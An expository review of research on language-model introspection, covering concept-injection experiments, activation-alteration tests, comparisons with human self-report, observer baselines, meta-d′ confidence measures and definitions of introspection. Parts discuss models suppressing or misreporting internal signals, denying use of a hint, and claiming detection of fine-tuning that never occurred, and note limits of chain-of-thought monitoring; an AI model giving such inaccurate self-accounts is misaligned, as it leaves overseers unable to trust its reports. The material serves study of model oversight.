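Models seem to be much better at noticing an injection than at saying what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. In a few dozen trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect anything.

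When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" seems to be its default, because when just told to name a word, it gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whereas a model with partial access to an injected "bread" might guess something close, such as "cake". Lederman and Mahowald compare the models' behavior to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a genuine detection is followed by an invented explanation. The comparison is loose, since people's invented reasons at least suit the situation.

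Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, it may not have recognised it, because injecting "bread" also makes the model more likely to write about bread. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this in Qwen. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. If Claude works in the same way, the correct names in Lindsey's experiment are weaker evidence of introspection than the detections.

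Some of the detections are doubtful too. With injections at many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received a thought. At one setting without this problem, it still claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It said yes to the original question more often, so a tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the result.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They found components they call gates, which favour the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other components, each of which weakly suppresses the gates, and if they suppress the gates enough, Gemma can say yes. Returning the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers made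 the same change but had Gemma name a concept whether or not it had detected one, its accuracy fell only from 58% to 46%. Detecting a concept and naming it therefore depend on largely different parts of the network.

This mechanism responds to disturbances in many directions, and some of the components that suppress the gates are specific to particular concepts. That makes it more complicated than a detector of overly large activations. But it could work without any part of the network representing another part's state, so its existence doesn't settle whether Gemma meets the second-order requirement.

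### Signals that seldom reach the answer

Models may also detect more than they report. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models also learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse. But the rest of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to help. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

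Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect an injection after it has ended. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then removed it and asked the model about it. Any remaining trace had to be in the intermediate results that the network stores for earlier words. When they asked without further explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. It raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states.

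They also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in some late layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. An experimenter who looked only at the final answers would have missed most of this signal.

The traces contained some information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave Qwen a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the end of the model. They measured, in bits, how much information the choices gave about the injected concepts. Choices unrelated to the concepts would score 0, and perfect choices would score log₂ 9, or 3.17. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits. Qwen's choice was almost always right for "programming" and never right for "cats" or "bread".

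This seems to contradict the finding that models detect an injection without knowing its content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have a lasting effect that the model does not recognise as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. Their results give it some support, because the choices were most informative under a prompt where Qwen's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

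Qwen's answers also tracked injections when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights and asked whether it could detect this. With the same explanatory document, its answers distinguished trials with an injection from those without one 84% of the time, compared with 70% when the researchers described the injection correctly. Qwen was therefore claiming to detect fine-tuning that had not happened. The prompts also don't work equally well on every model, as the document that helped Qwen reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

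### Eight models that reported nothing useful

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no useful ability to report changes to their own activations. While the models worked on ordinary test questions, Ferrara altered their activations in ways such as setting them to zero, scaling them or adding noise, rather than injecting concepts. Ferrara then asked the models whether their computation had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham trials, in which nothing had been altered.

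The score is the probability that a model reports a change more strongly on an altered trial than on a sham one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of trials with two models, the score was 0.5007. In a smaller test of all eight models, Qwen2.5 7B never reported a change on either kind of trial. Mistral 7B reported one on 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials. Ferrara also compared the altered trials with random disturbances and with an observer that saw only the text. These controls would help check a success, but no model did reliably better than chance.

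Simple classifiers identified the alterations from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. A copy of Qwen fine-tuned to report one kind of alteration classified all 200 of its test trials correctly. Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from the internal state to the report. But a classifier can find information that the rest of the network never uses, so there may have been no such path until the fine-tuning created one.

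Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was lower on altered trials (0.62) than on sham trials (0.86). People who failed to notice that a computer had deflected their cursor were similarly less sure of their answers when the deflection was larger. Qwen's result was the clearest of this kind among the eight models, so it needs replicating.

Model size can't be the only reason Ferrara found so little, because Llama 3.1 8B detected some injections in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Most of the other studies searched for the layer and strength that worked best, while Ferrara tested most models at a single layer. Ferrara's alterations also had no particular meaning. Lindsey found that Claude had more trouble detecting random vectors than concepts, and that random vectors prompted a report in only 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength.

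### Injected and natural states

The successful experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on a model's internal state, because the text was the same with and without an injection. But the models seem to have detected mostly that something was unusual. This would explain why Qwen guessed "apple", why several models mistook a strange prompt for an injection, and why Qwen agreed that it had been fine-tuned. This may be less true of Claude, since its successes included naming the concept and nobody has given it the prompt-only test.

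A model may detect only that something is unusual, and even that signal may seldom reach its answer. Gemma's gates, for example, can suppress a report of an anomaly just as they could suppress a more specific report. A developer therefore can't take a "no" as evidence that nothing happened inside the model. The rates in these studies are also weak evidence about today's leading systems, because Lindsey's best models date from 2025 and the later studies used open-weight models.

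Concept injection lets researchers plant a known cause inside the system they are questioning, which they cannot do with people. Johansson could swap a photograph but could not plant a preference in a participant's mind.

But injected states are artificial. Claude would hardly represent bread that strongly in a conversation about something else, and Lindsey warns that it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary use. A typist who notices someone jogging her elbow may still not know which finger types the letter B. Similarly, a model might detect an injected "bread" and still say that it carried the 1 when it added two numbers another way.

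A state that arises by itself, such as Claude's apparent plan to end a line with "rabbit", would make a better test. Before Claude wrote the line, researchers could ask which word it planned to end with, then change the plan and see whether its answer changed too.

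## What the human results imply for testing models

How accurately people describe themselves depends on what they are describing. They know fairly well how much a kitchen mattered to them when they chose a home, but most of the catchers misdescribed their own gaze. If researchers asked Claude which rhyme it was planning, its score would therefore be worth comparing only with the scores of people who answered the same kind of question.

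### Matching the tasks

| Level of the question | Asked of people | Asked of models | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Where are you aiming, now that the cursor misses? | Did the hint lead you to this answer? | Well, if both can report while they work |
| Weights | How much did size matter when you chose a home? | How much did noise matter when you chose a washing machine? | Well, although researchers trained the model's preferences into it |
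| Movements or features | Did your gaze rise or fall before the catch? | Which concept is active in your network? | Loosely, because an injected concept plays no part in an ordinary task |
| Mechanism | How did your brain retrieve the sum of 6 and 9? | Which components added 6 and 9? | Well, but nobody expects people to know |

Human and model scores are most comparable for reports of how much weight each factor had in a choice. People choosing homes averaged a correlation of 0.80 between reported and actual weights, and the largest model that Atkinson and colleagues trained reached 0.83. When describing their strategies, both people and models leave things out, such as the implicit part of a correction or a hint that changed the answer.

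People don't know what their own neurons are doing, which is a good reason not to expect Claude to describe the two pathways it used for addition. But carrying the 1 is a strategy, and people can usually say whether they used it, so their ignorance of their neurons doesn't excuse Claude's claim that it carried the 1.

How the model produced its answer also matters. Claude computed 36 + 59 without writing down any steps, so the fair comparison is with people describing a fast skill, such as pressing a key or recognising a face. Someone doing long addition on paper can look back at her written steps, such as the 1 she carried, when she describes her method.

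A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud. According to *Effects of thinking aloud on cognitive effort in translation*, Ericsson and Simon thought that speaking aloud gives a nearly complete record of what people attend to, but leaves out automated processes. However, a person who stops speaking can go on thinking in much the same way, while a model that isn't allowed to write can no longer use written steps to work out its answer.

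### Whether people should set the standard

The best argument for a human baseline is that people fail some of these tests too. The catchers confidently misdescribed their gaze, but nobody would call them liars, and people can still report their aims and preferences quite well. A model's failure to describe its low-level processing therefore doesn't prove that it can't introspect. Calling it dishonest requires even more evidence, because the model would have to have the right description available and give a different one.

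This argument is only a reason not to conclude too much from a failed report. It doesn't make the report more useful, and it applies only where people fail at the same level. For example, the fact that typists don't know where the B key is doesn't excuse a model that denies using a hint.

A good score is also weaker evidence of introspection in a model than in a person. A model can learn people's explanations without learning the procedures they describe, so its own explanations may sound right, or even contain the mistakes people make, regardless of how it did the task. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" for this reason.

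A model that describes itself as accurately as people do may also be too inaccurate for some uses, such as explaining a bank's loan decisions. If the bank's model gives the true reason 80% of the time, it will misinform 2,000 of every 10,000 applicants. Loan officers might do no better, but different officers make different mistakes, while a single model may repeat the same mistake in every branch. Ferrara argues that oversight methods relying on a model's own account, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, need checking against an internal record.

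Developers can also improve and check models in ways they can't with people, for example by rerunning a decision with one factor changed. They have little reason to settle for human accuracy if a model can do better. However, training can also teach a model to report a state correctly without relying on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes training with interventions as a remedy.

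The human results therefore help us interpret a model's failures, but they are a poor guide to how accurate its reports need to be. They are more useful for designing tests.

### Asking a fair question

Researchers should first decide which level of explanation they are asking about. Newell and Shanks make this point about Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. The shoppers may have compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair unless it seemed worse. The last pair would then win because of its place in the sequence, even though the shoppers were judging only quality. Newell and Shanks say that asking the shoppers whether position influenced them is like asking someone who chose the flat she saw on Thursday whether the day of the week influenced her.

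Researchers who want to know what would have changed a model's answer, not just how it decided, should therefore ask about that directly, for example by asking whether it would have answered differently without the hint.

Testers should also ask about something the model could have used to do the task. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argue that people who can't state the rules of an artificial grammar may have memorised fragments of the strings they saw, in which case they have no rule to report. If a model accepts TPPX because it contains the familiar fragments TP and PX, testers should mark that explanation correct, even if the model can't state the grammar.

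Tests should ask models to recognise the right description as well as compose one. Many of Reilly and Doherty's students could pick out their own judgment policies even though they had described them poorly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* gave models a similar kind of choice by asking whether researchers had altered their hidden states and, if so, at which position.

If the question is how Claude adds two numbers, the options might include carrying the 1, combining a rough estimate with the last digit, remembering the whole sum, and none of these. But a list of options can help a model that has no self-knowledge. For example, a model trained on text about Anthropic's research might choose the rough estimate because of that text. Any observers should therefore see the same list.

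Researchers question people soon after a task because people forget. A model can usually reread the conversation, so the main risk in waiting is that it will infer its answers from what it wrote. Ferrara's design includes questions before the model writes anything and after it finishes the task. One version of the later test removes the task and the model's answer from the conversation, which separates the effect of delay from that of rereading.

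Asking for a report can also change the performance. Thinking aloud has almost no effect on average, but *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) found large effects in two of four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered students' accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose the better of two gambles. Ericsson and Simon's theory could explain the addition result, because the task puts a heavy load on memory, but it predicted no change for the gambles. Only six students did each task under each condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test for such effects instead of relying on theory to rule them out.

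After every prediction, Lagnado and colleagues had people rate how much they had relied on each cue. A further experiment showed that making these ratings did not affect overall accuracy. With a model, a researcher can save the conversation once the answer is complete and ask about it in a copy, so the question can't have affected the answer. If the model has to report before or during the task, the researcher can run the same items without the report and compare the answers one by one, since overall accuracy can stay the same if some answers improve and others get worse.

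Tests of grounding need sham trials like Ferrara's, because a model that always reports a change will be right on every altered trial. Ferrara also used random disturbances as a control, and these should affect the model's output about as much as the real alteration does. If a model reports both equally often, it may be detecting general disruption. This control is hard to apply, and Ferrara achieved a close match in only one of the eight models.

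*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* provides some evidence that injection tests can tell us about states that arise on their own. In its models, the components that detected anomalies also helped report signals that arose inside the network.

### Adding an observer

Several studies of models have included the kind of outside observers that made Nisbett and Wilson's results so informative. Binder, Li, Song, and Blandfort and Pawar all compared models' self-reports with other models' predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes another example, in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than other models' judgments did. A 2026 forum post complained that researchers studying models had dropped outside observers, which was true of the posts it surveyed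 but not of the research literature.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their tasks included having models predict a particular word of an answer, and predict what decision a model would reach about an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the researchers compared each model with the average of the other models, so the best of those models might have done as well as the model predicting itself.

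An observer's score also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a model chooses flats for 100 imaginary clients, weighing five attributes for each. Researchers estimate the 500 weights from its choices, and the weights the model reports correlate with these estimates at 0.70. A second model, the observer, reads only the client descriptions. It can guess, for example, that a pianist needs thick walls, and its guessed weights correlate with the estimates at 0.40.

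The reports account for 49% of the variation in the weights (0.70 squared), and the observer's guesses for 16%. The reports therefore contain information that this observer could not get from common sense and the descriptions. Someone who knows no more than the observer would do better to ask the model than to guess. But the observer had less information than the model, so this isn't evidence of privileged access. It also doesn't show that the model observed itself choosing, since the model might have a stored fact about what pianists need.

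Now suppose the observer also sees 50 of the model's choices for each client, and its score rises to 0.70. The model's reports are as accurate as before and still useful to anyone without a record of its choices. But they are no longer evidence of privileged access, because the observer did equally well using only the model's behaviour. The model could still have such access, since its reports could have come directly from its preferences while the observer inferred those preferences from the choices.

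The researchers could learn more by combining the reports with the observer's guesses. If r is the correlation between the two, the best weighted combination has a correlation R with the actual weights, where

R² = (0.70² + 0.70² − 2 × 0.70 × 0.70 × r) / (1 − r²) = 0.98 / (1 + r)

Suppose a model's reports about its skills and an observer's guesses each correlate 0.70 with the model's measured performance. If the reports and guesses correlate 0.95 with each other, combining them raises the correlation with performance only to about 0.71. If they correlate 0.50, combining them raises it to about 0.81. But combining two observers' guesses would also improve accuracy if the observers made different random errors, so researchers should check whether adding the model's reports helps more than adding a second observer's guesses.

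These comparisons need a lot of data. If the 500 weights are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.65 to 0.74. With only nine weights, as when one person is choosing a home, it would run from 0.07 to 0.93.

The observer may also need the same training as the model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* suggests training a different model to predict the first model's responses. It also says that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without fine-tuning.

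### Scoring confidence with meta-d′

Confidence is one of the easier self-reports to check, because researchers often know which answers were right. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, distinguish two ways in which confidence can be accurate. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It has good metacognitive sensitivity if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that gave 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one would have perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration.

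Sensitivity, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, is hard to compare between models because it depends on their skill at the task. More cases are clear to a skilled model, and confidence is easy to get right in clear cases. A skilled model may therefore have higher sensitivity than a weaker one even if it is no better at judging itself.

Psychologists deal with this by using a measure called meta-d′. On a task with two possible answers, d′ measures how well someone tells the two apart, as it did for witnesses shown the robber or an innocent man. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the confidence ratings the researchers observed. Dividing by the actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency:

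M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose one model has a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, and another has a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.9. The first model's confidence separates right from wrong answers better, but the second makes better use of the information it has, with an M-ratio of 0.9 compared with 0.7. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence carries more information than expected. This can happen if someone gets more information after answering but before rating their confidence.

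Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1, so the models used much, but not all, of the available information when judging their own answers. GPT-5 was much better than the other models at detecting the missing "the", with a d′ more than twice that of either. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the researchers could not tell whether the difference was large enough to matter, so GPT-5 was not clearly better at judging its own answers.

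Recent work suggests that the M-ratio is not completely independent of skill, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) says it is undefined for open-ended questions. That paper instead measured how much information a model's confidence gives about whether its answers are correct. This amount varied nearly twofold across four models, and a model's accuracy did not predict it.

A high M-ratio is also not evidence of privileged access, because a model may be less confident about questions that would look hard to anyone, and an observer could rate those questions the same way.

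### Tests that need no self-report

Psychologists can't ask animals how confident they are, so they let them skip difficult trials and see which ones they skip. Ackerman adapted this idea for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a record of a teammate's performance, then either answers each question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. A model with a useful sense of its own confidence should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman used an earlier test to identify those questions.

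A model might instead pass on questions that just look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and, where available, people's ratings of difficulty. After these controls, the correlation between having answered a question correctly earlier and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced earlier correctness with the model's earlier uncertainty, measured by the probabilities it gave the possible answers. So the models used some information about their own uncertainty, but not very well.

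Low scores in this game can have other causes. Some models rarely used the teammate, even when it had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than either member alone, and it did so on two sets of questions.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model has to work out what it would have said and then avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman also measured how often they did so when told that the earlier answer had been lost. The score is

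(change rate in the game − change rate when told it was lost) / (1 − change rate when told it was lost)

If a model changes 25% of its answers after hearing they were lost and 55% in the game, it scores 0.40, because its rate rose by 30 percentage points out of a possible 75. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Some models might have succeeded by choosing implausible answers or answering more randomly, but Ackerman found that these strategies did not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so today's models may do better than any of them.

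In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use an internal sense of confidence to decide whether to answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. For Gemma 3 27B, they took its average activations on questions where it was more confident and subtracted its average activations on questions where it was less confident. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations on new questions made it decline fewer of them, and subtracting it made it decline more. Gemma's decisions therefore depended on an internal state related to confidence, and this finding doesn't rely on Gemma's own reports about that state.

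Kumaran and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' answer probabilities did, but they still helped predict when models would decline to answer. A self-report can therefore help predict what a model will do even when it is a mediocre guide to whether the model is right.

These methods suit confidence and planned answers, because a model can act on them in a simple game. It is harder to think of a game that would reveal whether a model knows it carried a 1 when adding two numbers.

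### Human and non-human introspection

In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023) give a definition of introspection that fits tests like Ackerman's. On their definition, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its current behaviour. They keep the definition broad because a richer one might build in assumptions that hold only for people. We know of kinds of perception unlike our own, such as infrared detection in snakes and echolocation in bats, but we have no such familiar examples for introspection.

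Kammerer and Frankish describe several ways introspection could vary. The link between a state and its representation might be direct, as with a mercury thermometer, or indirect, as with the outside temperature on a phone's weather app. The result might resemble a sensation or a belief, and the system might or might not be able to change how the process works. A model could therefore introspect without having words for what it detected. But even on this broad definition, a scientist who studied her own brain scans would not normally be introspecting, because she could not use the results to guide what she was doing at the time.

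Kammerer and Frankish don't require a system to represent its states *as* mental states. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring one process to represent another as a state of the system. Song and colleagues instead ask whether a model's report is more reliable than an outsider's. A model that uses its uncertainty to hand difficult questions to a teammate could meet Kammerer and Frankish's standard but fail Song and colleagues' test, because an outsider could predict its mistakes just as well.

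In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that broad definitions of introspection leave out what makes it special. Zakharova thinks introspection requires a persistent subject who has the mental states, and that a language model is no more such a subject than the narrator of a fictional diary. Zakharova also objects that broad definitions would count ordinary self-regulation as introspection in many systems that clearly don't introspect. These objections matter if we want to treat introspection as evidence of consciousness, but they matter less to an auditor, who can use an accurate report about a hint whether or not a persistent subject is behind it.

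Another of Zakharova's objections is easier to test. Someone who feels a headache can't be mistaken about whose head hurts. Zakharova argues that a model can make this kind of mistake, because it bases its reports on text that could equally describe another system. Concept injection partly avoids the objection, because the text doesn't reveal the answer. But researchers should also ask the model whether a different model received an injected thought, as Lederman and Mahowald did, since Qwen often claimed that the other model had received one too.
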